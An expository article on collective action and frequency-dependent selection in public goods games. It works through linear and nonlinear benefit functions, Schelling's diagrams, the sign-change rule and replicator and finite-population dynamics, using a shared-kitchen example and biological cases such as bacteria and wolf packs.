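# Frequency-dependent selection in collective action problems: how the share of contributors and free-riders changes incentives

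## What contributors and free-riders earn

A collective action problem arises when the members of a group would all gain if they contributed to something they share, but each does better by leaving the others to contribute. Social scientists study such problems among taxpayers, trade unionists and fishing fleets, and biologists study them among bacteria and hunting animals. The agents can also be computer programs. What an agent earns depends on how many others contribute, so the reward for contributing can change as the share of contributors changes. If the behaviour that earns more also spreads, through reproduction or imitation, that share changes in turn. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's advantage depends on how common it is.

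When one of five housemates spends an hour cleaning their shared kitchen, only that person gives up the time, but all five enjoy the result. Each prefers a clean kitchen to a filthy one but would rather someone else did the work. *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, a study of group size in such problems, lists a clean house among its examples, along with potluck dinners and online reviews.

### Olson's argument

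The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its best-known statement in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that unless a group is quite small, or something such as coercion or a separate reward intervenes, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Many social scientists of the time had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to further it, much as a single person acts on a personal interest.

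Groups pursue public goods, which Olson defined as goods that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member consumes them. A manufacturer who helps fund a lobby for a tariff bears the full cost of the donation but would get the higher price even without donating. Olson's hardest test case was the state, which can draw on patriotism and a common culture and provides law and order that everyone needs. Yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions rather than taxes.

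Olson also considered the objection that a rational member will keep paying because others may quit if one member does. He answered that in a large organisation, one missing payment doesn't noticeably add to anyone else's burden, so nobody else stops paying because of it. This answer is much weaker for a small group, such as five people sharing a kitchen, who notice when one of them stops cleaning, and Olson exempted small groups from his conclusion.

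### The linear public goods game

A contributor incurs a cost c to help produce the shared benefit, while a free-rider incurs no cost and still receives the benefit. Agents interact in groups of n, drawn from a population of N. The number of contributors in a group is i, and the share of contributors in the population is x. The share of contributors in a group, i/n, can be quite different from x. For example, in a town where half of all people clean (x = 0.5), some houses will have five cleaners and some will have none.

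The standard model is the linear public goods game. Each contributor puts c into a common pool, the pool grows by a return factor r, and all n members receive equal parts of it, whether they paid or not. With i contributors in the group, the payoffs are:

- free-rider: rci/n
- contributor: rci/n − c

Suppose five people share a house, and an hour's cleaning lowers the cleaner's payoff by 1 but is worth 3 to the house as a whole, so n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. Each hour of cleaning then gives every housemate 0.6.

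| Contributors in the group (i) | Each free-rider earns | Each contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 | 10 |

If all five clean, each earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns nothing. But a cleaner gets back only r/n = 0.6 units for each unit contributed, and the rest of the benefit goes to the others. The dilemma exists whenever r lies between 1 and n, because each unit contributed then produces more than one unit for the group but returns less than one to the contributor.

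Olson's exception for small groups follows from the same arithmetic. He expected a member to supply a good alone if that member's own gain exceeded the cost. Here each member gains rc/n from a contribution that costs c, so the condition is r > n. In a house of two, with r still at 3, a housemate benefits from cleaning even if the other never does. Olson also noted that when members value the good differently, the one with the largest stake tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

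Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, regard linear public goods as probably the exception in nature, and cite an earlier review that found none outside behavioural experiments. This casts doubt on the clean house and the potluck dinner as examples of linear goods. The doubt seems fair, since a fifth hour of scrubbing rarely does as much for a kitchen as the first. A constant r is a convention, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* because real returns often vary with the make-up of the group.

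### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The within-group gap is a contributor's payoff minus a free-rider's payoff in the same group. The gain from contributing is what one agent would earn by contributing minus what the same agent would earn by free-riding, with everyone else's choice held fixed. In the table for the kitchen example, the within-group gap is the difference between two payoffs in the same row, and it is always −1. The gain from contributing compares payoffs in adjacent rows, because a housemate who cleans also raises the number of contributors by one. If two others are cleaning, a third housemate earns 1.2 by free-riding and 0.8 by joining in. The gain is therefore −0.4, so the incentive to free-ride is much weaker than the within-group gap suggests.

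Nothing in this depends on linearity. Let the benefit function B(i) be what each member receives, before costs, when i members contribute. A free-rider earns B(i) and a contributor earns B(i) − c, so the within-group gap is

[B(i) − c] − B(i) = −c,

whatever the shape of B. For an agent in a group where j others contribute, the gain from contributing is

g(j) = [B(j + 1) − c] − B(j) = B(j + 1) − B(j) − c.

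The gain from contributing, g(j), is positive whenever one more contributor raises everyone's benefit by more than c. If the kitchen's return factor rises to 6, each hour of cleaning gives every housemate 1.2. A housemate then gains 0.2 by cleaning, no matter what the others do, but still ends up 1 behind every free-rider. If B is curved, g(j) can be positive for some values of j and negative for others. Hauert and McAvoy point out that when contributing brings a net gain, an agent that stops contributing accepts a loss in order to impose a larger one on everyone else, which makes free-riding an act of spite.

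*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports a laboratory experiment with 182 male volunteers from a German university. Players in groups of four each had 20 money units to keep or contribute, and the return factor was 1.6. If all four contributed everything, each would earn 32. If one player kept his 20 while the others gave theirs, he would earn 44 and they would each earn 24. The within-group gap is then 24 − 44 = −20, and the free-rider's gain from contributing is 32 − 44 = −12.

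Both numbers are negative, so a player who cared only about money would give nothing. But *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on age and decision-making, cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which people contributed 37.7% of their money on average. Payoffs describe the incentive an agent faces, but they aren't enough to predict how people will behave.

The relevant comparison depends on who competes with whom. If agents compete only within their own group, it is the within-group gap, and free-riders earn more. If they compete across a large population that forms its groups at random, it is the gain from contributing. Contributors and free-riders then have the same number of other contributors in their groups on average, but a contributor also receives part of its own contribution. The average contributor's payoff minus the average free-rider's is therefore G(x), the average of g(j)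 over the groups that form when the share of contributors is x.

Contributors can earn less than free-riders in every mixed group and still earn more on average. Suppose people live in random pairs, with r = 3 and c = 1, and half the population contributes. Two contributors who live together earn 2 each, and two free-riders earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the contributor earns 0.5 and the free-rider 1.5. Across the population, contributors average 1.25 and free-riders 0.75. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every group reverses in the total. Groups of only contributors raise the contributors' average, and groups of only free-riders lower the free-riders' average.

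### Schelling's diagram

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) devised a graph that shows the gain from contributing for every possible number of contributors. He began with a magazine report on ice hockey players. One player admitted that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but said he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

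Schelling assumed that all agents are alike, that each has two options, and that only the number of others choosing each option matters. In the diagram, the horizontal axis shows j, the number of others who contribute. One curve shows the payoff from contributing and another shows the payoff from free-riding, and g(j) is the first payoff minus the second. For the kitchen with r = 3, both curves are straight lines. The free-rider line rises from 0 to 2.4 as j goes from 0 to 4, and the contributor line is always 0.4 lower, so free-riding is the better choice whatever the others do.

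In the kitchen example, both lines rise because every housemate, including those who clean, benefits from another cleaner. The lines need not be parallel. When whalers agree to a quota, a vessel outside the agreement may catch more as more vessels limit their catch, so the gap between the lines widens and the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of contributors. The temptation shrinks when people split the bill for a lighthouse, because each new payer lowers the price of joining for the next.

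Where the curves cross, the gain from contributing is zero. The crossing is a stable mix if the contributor curve is higher to its left and lower to its right, because the population then moves back towards the crossing from either side. Schelling's example is the tow cable. A stranded driver needs only one cable between two cars, so carrying one is worthwhile if few others do and wasteful if most do. The crossing is a tipping point if the curves are the other way round, as with visible weapons. A person may prefer to go unarmed only if everyone else is unarmed, so people rearm if the unarmed share is below the crossing and disarm if it is above. Curves that bend can cross twice. For example, few people bother to attend a committee meeting that will lack a quorum or one that will be full anyway, but attending is worthwhile in between.

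Schelling did not write down a rule for how people adjust their choices. Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, added one, under which the share choosing an option rises whenever that option has the higher payoff. Their model confirms the tipping point but qualifies the stable mix. If people revise their choices at intervals and react strongly, the share can overshoot the point where the two payoffs are equal and swing around it. Schelling had assumed damped adjustment when he concluded that the mix was stable.

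The diagram also shows the smallest group that gains by contributing together when nobody else contributes, which Schelling labelled k. A horizontal line from the left end of the free-rider curve marks what everyone earns if all free-ride, and k is the smallest number of contributors at which the contributor curve is above that line. A lone cleaner in the kitchen earns −0.4, but two cleaners earn 0.2 each, so k = 2. In the linear game generally, k is the smallest whole number above n/r. Reaching k does not make an agreement hold, because the other three housemates earn 1.2 each from the two cleaners' work, and either cleaner could move from 0.2 to 0.6 by quitting.

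Whether k grows with group size depends on the good. With r fixed at 3, a house of ten needs at least four cleaners before they gain from cleaning. A lighthouse's light is worth the same to each ship however many others use it, so the same few owners can break even on it whether the fleet is large or small. For whaling, Schelling thought that the number of vessels outside the agreement matters most, because if enough of them hunt without limit, no number of restrained vessels can make restraint worthwhile.

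### Advantage that depends on the share

Selection is any process in which types that earn more become more common, whether through reproduction, imitation or replacement. The replicator equation expresses this rule mathematically. Selection is frequency-dependent if a type's advantage depends on how common the types are. Under negative frequency dependence, a type benefits from being rare. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, gives the example of song thrushes, which learn to look for the most common colour of snail and so spare the rare one. Under positive frequency dependence, a type benefits from being common. The science-video publisher JoVE describes this in butterfly mimicry, where predators learn to avoid a warning pattern they meet often.

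Ronald Fisher raised the possibility that a genotype's success might depend on the frequencies of other genotypes, and J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright were among the first to treat this idea mathematically (Heino, Metz and Kaitala 1997, *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection*). In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying animal conflict and cooperation took it up, and their work led to evolutionary game theory (Svensson and Connallon 2018, *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*).

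If G(x) falls as contributors become more common, selection on them is negatively frequency-dependent, and a stable mix can exist where G(x) passes through zero. If G(x) rises, selection is positively frequency-dependent, and the point where it crosses zero is a tipping point. The linear game is a borderline case because G(x) is the same at every share, −0.4 in the kitchen example. The classical test for frequency dependence in biology, as Heino and colleagues describe it, is whether the ratio of the two types' fitnesses varies with their shares. If fitness is 1 plus the payoff, a contributor's fitness is 0.6 of a free-rider's when contributors are very rare and about 0.88 when they are nearly universal, so the linear game is frequency-dependent by this test. If fitness grows exponentially with payoff, the ratio is constant and the game is not frequency-dependent. Free-riders have higher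 fitness at every share in both cases.

Free-riders' advantage over contributors reduces the population's average earnings. In the kitchen game, the average is (r − 1)cx, or 2x, so it falls from 2 towards 0 as selection drives down the share of contributors, x. Svensson and Connallon credit Wright with the general point that selection can lower a population's average fitness when the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are.

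## How the share of contributors changes the gain from contributing

With j other contributors in its group, an agent's gain from contributing is

g(j) = B(j + 1) − B(j) − c

Here B(j + 1) − B(j) is how much one more contributor adds to each member's benefit. The benefit the others produce cancels out, however large it is, because the agent receives it whether or not it contributes.

Agents don't all face the same j. Suppose a large population with a share x of contributors forms its groups at random. Each of the n − 1 other members of an agent's group then contributes with probability x, and the average gain from contributing is

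G(x) = Σ C(n − 1, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(n − 1 − j) · g(j),

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The term C(n − 1, j) counts the ways of picking j contributors from the n − 1 others. The term x^j is the probability that all of those j contribute, and (1 − x)^(n − 1 − j) is the probability that none of the rest do. Multiplied together, the three terms give the binomial probability that exactly j others contribute.

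In a town where a quarter of the people clean, the probability that a member of a five-person house has no other cleaner at home is 0.75^4, or 0.316. The probabilities of one, two, three and four other cleaners are 0.422, 0.211, 0.047 and 0.004. G(0.25) is the average of g(0) to g(4), weighted by these probabilities. If more of the town cleans, higher values of j get more weight, but the values of g(j) don't change.

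Group size also affects the weights. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) identifies group size and the shape of the benefit function as two key features of the environment in such games, and notes that larger groups are more likely to contain a mix of types. If half the population contributes, half of all pairs contain only one type, compared with one in sixteen groups of five.

The formula for G(x) needs a correction in small populations, because a contributor can't be its own housemate and so has slightly fewer contributors among its housemates than a free-rider does. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2015) showed in *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games* that, for agents that contribute with some probability, selection favours contributing only if the average increment, multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), exceeds c. In the kitchen with a return factor of 6, the increment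 is 1.2 and the cost is 1. In a town of 25 people, the corrected increment is 1.2 × 20/24 = 1, so contributors and free-riders earn the same on average. In a town of ten, free-riders earn 0.33 more, even though any one of them would gain 0.2 by cleaning. If the whole population forms a single group, the factor is zero and free-riders earn c more, whatever the shape of B.

### Why the share doesn't matter in the linear game

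In the linear game, B(i) = rci/n, so every new contributor adds rc/n to each member's benefit. The gain from contributing is therefore

g(j) = rc/n − c = c(r/n − 1)

for every j. The average of a constant is the same constant, so G(x) = c(r/n − 1) at every share. In the kitchen with r = 3 and n = 5, this is −0.4.

Payoffs are much higher when more people contribute. In a town where 90% of people clean, free-riders earn 2.16 on average and contributors earn 1.76. Where only 10% clean, free-riders earn 0.24 and contributors earn −0.16. Both types earn 1.92 less in the second town, but free-riders earn 0.4 more than contributors in both towns.

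*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) splits an agent's payoff in the linear game into two parts. One part depends only on what the others do, and the other is r/n − 1 if the agent contributes and zero if it doesn't (with c = 1). No term contains both the agent's choice and the others' choices, so the others can change the agent's payoff but not its incentive to contribute. Hauert and McAvoy describe the same property by noting that a linear game in a group of n is equivalent to a separate two-person game between each member and each of the others. In the kitchen example, a cleaner in effect gives up 0.1 per housemate to give that housemate 0.6, whether or not the housemate also cleans.

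The incentive can therefore depend on the share only if the increments vary with the number of contributors, or if some other mechanism, such as punishment, makes the reward for contributing depend on who else contributes. One such mechanism is a cost that contributors split among themselves, so each one's cost falls as more join. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, allow both the benefit and the cost to vary with the number of contributors. They point out that any sequence of values g(0), g(1), …, g(n − 1) can then arise from some public goods game. Predicting how the incentive changes with the share therefore requires knowing the cost and the shape of the benefit function, not just that the good is public.

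### A return factor that changes with the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy's model is about the simplest departure from the linear game. The return factor changes in equal steps, from r1 for a lone contributor to rn for a group in which everyone contributes. With i contributors it is

r(i) = r1 + (i − 1)d, where d = (rn − r1)/(n − 1),

and each member's benefit is B(i) = i · r(i) · c/n. If d is negative, the good has diminishing returns, as when the first hour of cleaning does the most for a kitchen. If d is positive, it has increasing returns, and contributions reinforce one another.

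A new contributor adds its own contribution to the pool and also changes the return on everybody else's. If j others contribute, the pool grows from j · r(j) · c to (j + 1) · r(j + 1) · c. Leaving out the factor c, the difference is

(j + 1)(r1 + jd) − j(r1 + (j − 1)d) = r1 + 2jd.

Each member receives 1/n of this, so

g(j) = c[(r1 + 2jd)/n − 1].

The gain is zero when r1 + 2jd = n. Solving for j gives Hauert and McAvoy's switching point:

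j* = (n − 1)(n − r1) / [2(rn − r1)]

With increasing returns, contributing pays if more than j* others contribute. With diminishing returns, it pays if fewer than j* do.

The gain for the population follows easily. An agent has (n − 1)x other contributors in its group on average, and because g(j) is a straight line, that average can take the place of j:

G(x) = c[(r1 + 2x(rn − r1))/n − 1]

This is zero at x* = (n − r1)/[2(rn − r1)].

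Suppose five people share a kitchen and c = 1. In one version the return factor falls from 7 to 3 as more of them clean, and in the other it rises from 3 to 7.

| Others who contribute (j) | Probability at x = 0.25 | g(j) when r1 = 7, rn = 3 | g(j) when r1 = 3, rn = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.211 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.004 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

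With diminishing returns, G(x) = 0.4 − 1.6x. With increasing returns, G(x) = −0.4 + 1.6x. Both are zero at x = 0.25, but as x grows, the first falls below zero there and the second rises above it. If 10% of the town cleans, cleaning brings an average gain of 0.24 under diminishing returns and an average loss of 0.24 under increasing returns. If half the town cleans, it brings an average loss of 0.4 under diminishing returns and an average gain of 0.4 under increasing returns. By the reasoning behind Schelling's diagram, a 25% share of cleaners is a stable mix under diminishing returns and a tipping point under increasing returns.

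Both crossings fall at a quarter for the same reason. Hauert and McAvoy write the two ends of the range as r1 = r − a and rn = r + a, where r is the midpoint and a measures the curvature. What a new contributor adds to the pool, in units of c, then runs from r − a for the first contributor to r + 3a for the last, passing r a quarter of the way along. If r equals n, as it does in both kitchens, a contributor's share of what it adds exactly repays its cost at that point, whatever the size of a.

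Larger groups reduce the gain from contributing in both versions. Suppose a sixth person moves into each house and the return factors still range between 7 and 3. With diminishing returns, the stable share of contributors falls from 25% to 12.5%. With increasing returns, the tipping point above which contributing is the better choice rises from 25% to 37.5% contributors.

A curved benefit function produces a crossing only if it curves enough. In one of Hauert and McAvoy's examples, groups have eight members and the midpoint of the return factor is 5. A stable mix exists only if the return factor falls from above 8 to below 2, and a tipping point exists only if it rises from below 4 to above 6. If the return factor changes less than this, free-riding has a higher payoff at every share of contributors, as in the linear game. Increasing returns need less curvature because the last contributor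 also raises the return on the other seven contributions.

The model has one odd feature when returns diminish steeply. In the kitchen where r falls from 7 to 3, each housemate's benefit is 3.2 with four cleaners and 3.0 with five, so the fifth cleaner makes the kitchen worse. Five people with mops may well get in each other's way, but most goods that level off don't go into reverse. An older model by Hauert and other colleagues, which both Peña and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues analyse, avoids this. In that model each contribution adds w times as much as the one before, so the increments shrink (if w is below 1) without ever turning negative. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that, in a large population,

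G(x) = b[1 + (w − 1)x]^(n − 1) − c,

where b is the benefit that each member gets from the first contribution. If the first two cleaners add 1.4 and 1, as in the kitchen with diminishing returns, then w = 0.714 and the crossing moves from 0.25 to 0.28. The choice of formula affects where the stable mix lies, but there is still exactly one.

### S-shaped benefits and the sign-change rule

Some goods have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later, so a graph of the benefit against the number of contributors is S-shaped. Zhang and colleagues describe this shape as the standard assumption about production in economics. Because an additional contribution adds most in the middle of the range, a person may gain from contributing only if some others contribute but not too many do. Schelling's committee meeting has this structure, since it is worth attending only when the quorum is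 in doubt.

Suppose each member of a five-person house receives 0, 0.4, 2.0, 4.0, 5.6 or 6.0 as the number of contributors goes from zero to five. If c = 1, the gains g(0) to g(4) are −0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.6. Averaging them with the binomial weights gives

G(x) = −0.6 + 4.8x(1 − x),

which is zero at about x = 0.15 and x = 0.85. Contributing pays on average between these two shares and not outside them. The lower crossing is a tipping point and the upper one is a stable mix.

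This example has a neat solution only because its numbers are symmetrical. In general, G(x) is a polynomial of degree up to n − 1, and for groups of more than five no general formula gives its zeros. For a long time, researchers handled each benefit function separately, with lengthy algebra or numerical methods. Peña and colleagues, and Archetti (2018) in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, use a shortcut based on the fact that G(x) has the form of a Bernstein polynomial. Its coefficients are the gains g(0), g(1), …, g(n − 1), and mathematicians already knew a good deal about how the coefficients of such a polynomial determine its shape.

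Most of the analysis relies on two properties of G(x). The first is that G(0) = g(0) and G(1) = g(n − 1), because an agent in a population of free-riders has no contributors in its group, and an agent in a population of contributors has n − 1. The second is the sign-change rule. The number of times G(x) crosses zero between x = 0 and x = 1 equals the number of sign changes in the sequence g(0), ..., g(n − 1), ignoring zeros, or is lower by an even number. Averaging over random groups can therefore remove sign changes but can't add any.

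The rule settles the simple cases without any calculation:

- If the gains never change sign, G(x) has no crossing, and either contributing or free-riding pays more at every share. The linear game belongs here (unless r = n, when the gain is always zero).
- If they change sign once, there is exactly one crossing. It is a stable mix if the gains go from positive to negative and a tipping point if they go from negative to positive. Benefits with diminishing or increasing returns throughout can produce at most one change.
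- If they change sign twice, as they can with an S-shaped benefit, there are either two crossings or none. (In a borderline case, G(x) touches zero without crossing it.)

When the gains change sign twice, G(x) may cross zero twice or not at all, depending on its highest value. Suppose the cost in the S-shaped example rises from 1 to 1.8. The gains become −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, which still change sign twice. An agent with exactly two other contributors in its group would gain 0.2 by contributing. But even when half the population contributes, the chance of having exactly two is only three in eight, and G(x) reaches its maximum of just −0.2. Contributing therefore brings an average loss at every share, even though each member would earn 4.2 if everyone contributed and nothing if nobody did. In this example, G(x) crosses zero twice when the cost is between 0.4 and 1.6.

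Archetti classifies the cases for S-shaped benefits by the cost of contributing. Free-riding has the higher payoff at every share of contributors if the cost is very high, and contributing does if the cost is very low. In between, there is usually a range of costs with both a tipping point and a stable mix. If the curve is lopsided, there is also a range of costs where the two payoffs are equal at only one share. That share is a stable mix if the benefit rises most steeply when few members contribute, and a tipping point if it rises most steeply when nearly all do.

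Archetti estimates where the crossings lie in large groups. Let b(x) be the benefit when a fraction x of the group contributes. In a group of n, one more contributor raises x by 1/n and the benefit by about b′(x)/n, where b′(x) is the slope of the curve. The crossings are therefore close to the points where this gain equals the cost c, or b′(x) = cn. For a smooth S-curve that is steepest at one half, with a maximum benefit of 1, a steepness parameter of 10, a cost of 0.01 and groups of 50, the estimates are about 0.21 and 0.79. They are more accurate for larger groups and less accurate for steeper curves. The extreme case, a benefit that jumps all at once at a certain number of contributors, needs a different approximation.

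The shortcut works less well outside this setting. Peña and colleagues note that three or more sign changes make it much harder to determine which of the possible patterns occurs. Archetti adds that games with more than two types of agent remain difficult to analyse.

### What shape real benefits have

In *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020) give a general reason to expect nonlinear benefits from goods that cells secrete. A molecule's effect on a cell usually follows an S-shaped curve as its concentration rises, either because the dose has to pass a threshold or because one bound molecule helps the next to bind.

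One review covers nine studies of cell populations. In one study, colonies of engineered *E. coli* grew faster as the share of bacteria producing a resistance-inducing molecule rose, and the growth rate followed an S-shaped curve. Colonies of *Pseudomonas putida* grew faster with more of an iron-scavenging molecule, but the improvement levelled off. In *Bacillus subtilis*, fewer than 15% of a colony's cells were enough to clear toxic acetate from the surroundings, so more contributors could have added little.

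Yeast, a fungal pathogen and cancer cells all grew fastest when the population contained both producers and non-producers, which is another sign of curvature. In a linear game with r above 1, each additional contributor raises the group's total payoff, so growth should peak when every cell contributes. One would expect a peak at an intermediate share if the last contributors lowered that total. For example, in the kitchen where r falls from 7 to 3, the house's total payoff is 12 with three or four cleaners but only 10 with five.

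These studies are good evidence that B is not a straight line, but they don't establish its exact shape. Most of them measured how fast whole colonies grew at different shares of producers, and a colony's growth depends on the producers' costs as well as on B. Heilmann, Krishna and Kerr (2015), in *Why do bacteria regulate public goods by quorum sensing?*, observed that researchers had not studied the benefits and costs of bacterial public goods in much experimental detail. Their theoretical argument suggests that even closely related goods can have differently shaped benefits. Bacteria secrete enzymes that cut proteins into pieces small enough to absorb. An enzyme that cuts from the end of the chain yields usable pieces from the start, so returns diminish as more enzyme accumulates. An enzyme that cuts at random places inside the chain rarely yields a small enough piece until there are many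 cuts, so returns increase at first.

*The Limits of Our Explanation* raises the same issue for *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that kills and digests other microbes in groups. Researchers often assume that this predation is a linear public goods game, and then look for whatever stops free-riders from taking over. If the benefit is curved or has a threshold, free-riders may not take over even without such a mechanism. Experiments on people rarely help determine the shape of the benefit, because the experimenters choose the benefit function and usually make it linear.

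Benefit functions are hard to infer from field data, as research on wolves hunting elk shows. Archetti and colleagues fitted a curve to the hunting success of wolf packs and treated it as the benefit from a given number of cooperating hunters. But MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012), who collected the data, found in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk* that success levelled off in groups of more than four because some wolves were holding back. Effort fell fastest among those with the most reason to free-ride, such as wolves without dependent offspring and those doing the dangerous work of grabbing the prey. The curve therefore relates success to the number of wolves present, not the number contributing. If a fifth and sixth wolf had hunted as hard as the first four, success might have continued to rise.

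Archetti and colleagues argue that because public goods in biology are nonlinear, contributors can persist alongside free-riders without punishment, even if they are no more likely than free-riders to meet other contributors. But nonlinearity isn't sufficient. In Hauert and McAvoy's groups of eight, the benefit function can curve noticeably and free-riders still do better than contributors at every share. Archetti and colleagues accept that no stable mix exists if the cost of contributing is too high relative to the benefit, and they give the sterile workers of social insects as a case where relatedness is necessary.

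Testing their conclusion on a particular good requires measuring B, c and n together, and field and laboratory studies tend to lack different ones. For the wolves, nobody has measured the cost of hunting on the same scale as the benefit. Archetti and colleagues used a hypothetical cost of 0.15 of the maximum benefit. On their curve, contributors die out if the cost is above roughly 0.2 of the maximum benefit, and the tipping point disappears if the cost is below about 0.08.

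For cells, the missing number is usually the group size, because it depends on how far a secreted molecule spreads. The cancer cells in the review produce a growth factor that their neighbours can also use. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* fitted a new model to data from an experiment on these cells, which had not measured how many neighbours share the growth factor. According to *Eco-evolutionary public goods shared among neighbors*, an account of the work by one of the researchers, this number determines how many equilibria exist and which are stable. In the model, small neighbourhoods favour producers, large ones favour free-riders, and intermediate ones are likely to let both coexist. Producing the growth factor also brings less benefit when the cells receive more nutrient serum.

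## How higher payoffs change the shares

The sign of G(x) shows which type earns more at a given share of contributors. How the share then changes depends on how agents acquire their type. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret the same mathematics in two ways. In the biological interpretation, agents inherit their type, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, agents copy others who earn more. Agents don't need to work out their best choice in either case.

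### The replicator equation

Suppose that agents reproduce, and that the number of agents of each type grows at a rate equal to the type's average payoff. The share of contributors then rises if they earn more than the population average:

dx/dt = x · (contributors' average payoff − population's average payoff)

Free-riders make up a fraction 1 − x of the population, so a contributor's lead over the population average is 1 − x times its lead over a free-rider. That lead is G(x), which gives the replicator equation for two types:

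dx/dt = x(1 − x)G(x)

Imitation leads to the same equation. Suppose one agent at a time looks at another at random. A free-rider looks at a contributor with probability (1 − x)x, and a contributor looks at a free-rider with the same probability. The observer copies the other agent with probability one half, plus a small amount proportional to the other agent's payoff minus its own. The random switches cancel on average, which leaves a net flow proportional to x(1 − x)G(x). Change is slow when either type is rare, because few agents then look at the other type.

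Selection can also work through replacement. In the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, an agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Hauert and McAvoy show that in a large population this process divides the rate of change by the average fitness. Shares therefore change faster when average fitness is low, but in the same direction.

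Equivalently, the ratio of contributors to free-riders grows at the rate G(x). In the linear kitchen with r = 3, G(x) is −0.4 at every share, so the ratio falls from 9:1 to 1:9 in 11 units of time. The length of a unit depends on how often agents reproduce or reconsider.

### Rest points and stability

A rest point is a share at which dx/dt = 0. The equation has one at x = 0, one at x = 1, and one wherever G(x) = 0. The first two exist because when everyone is the same type, there is nobody of the other type to copy or to reproduce. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) note in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that groups of n can produce up to n − 1 rest points between 0 and 1, while pairs can produce only one.

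A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Let x* be a share where G(x*) = 0, and move the population a small distance y away from it. Near x*, G(x) is approximately its slope G′(x*) times y, so

dy/dt ≈ x*(1 − x*)G′(x*) · y

The disturbance shrinks if the slope of G(x) is negative and grows if it is positive. A mix is therefore stable where G(x) falls through zero and is a tipping point where G(x) rises through zero. When everyone free-rides or everyone contributes, the sign of G(x) is enough to determine stability. A population of free-riders is stable if g(0) is negative, because a lone contributor then earns less than the free-riders. A population of contributors is stable if g(n − 1) is positive.

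The two kitchens with a variable return factor both have a rest point at x = 0.25. With diminishing returns (r falls from 7 to 3) the slope of G(x) is −1.6, and with increasing returns (r rises from 3 to 7) it is +1.6. Since 0.25 × 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.3, a small disturbance shrinks or grows at a rate of 0.3, which halves or doubles it about every 2.3 units of time. Solving the equation from x = 0.10 and x = 0.40 gives these shares of contributors:

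| Time | Diminishing returns, from 0.10 | Diminishing returns, from 0.40 | Increasing returns, from 0.10 | Increasing returns, from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.256 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With diminishing returns, both populations approach the stable mix of 25% contributors, where contributors and free-riders each earn 1.25 on average. Each would earn 2 if everyone contributed, but selection doesn't lead there because it depends only on the difference between the two types' payoffs. At 25%, another contributor would still raise the town's average payoff, but contributors no longer earn more than free-riders.

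With increasing returns, the outcome depends on the initial share of contributors. The population that starts at 0.10 loses its contributors and ends up earning nothing, while the one that starts at 0.40 ends with everyone contributing and earning 6.

### Chance in a finite population

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a town of 20 people, a few unlucky imitations can eliminate a type that earns more. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, model this with a rule for single acts of imitation. Two agents are picked at random, and the first copies the second with probability

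1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the second agent's payoff minus the first's, and β is the strength of selection. If β = 0, the first agent copies with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. If the second agent earns 0.24 more, the probability is 0.56 for β = 1 and 0.92 for β = 10. Agents sometimes copy someone who earns less, but this becomes rarer as β grows.

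Let X be the number of contributors in a population of N, and let D(X) be the average contributor's payoff minus the average free-rider's. X changes by at most one at a time, and only when the two agents being compared are of different types. A decrease is exp(−βD(X)) times as likely as an increase, where β is the strength of selection. If D(X) is positive, contributors tend to spread, but a run of decreases can still eliminate them.

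Without mutation, a type that disappears never comes back, so one type must eventually take over. Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability of this fixation from the chances of each step. Let φ(X) be the probability that contributors take over when there are X of them, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. Each increase, φ(X + 1) − φ(X), is exp(−βD(X)) times the increase before it, and all N increases add up to 1. The first of them is the fixation probability of a single contributor among free-riders:

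ρ_C = 1 / [1 + e^(−βD(1)) + e^(−β(D(1) + D(2))) + … + e^(−β(D(1) + … + D(N − 1)))]

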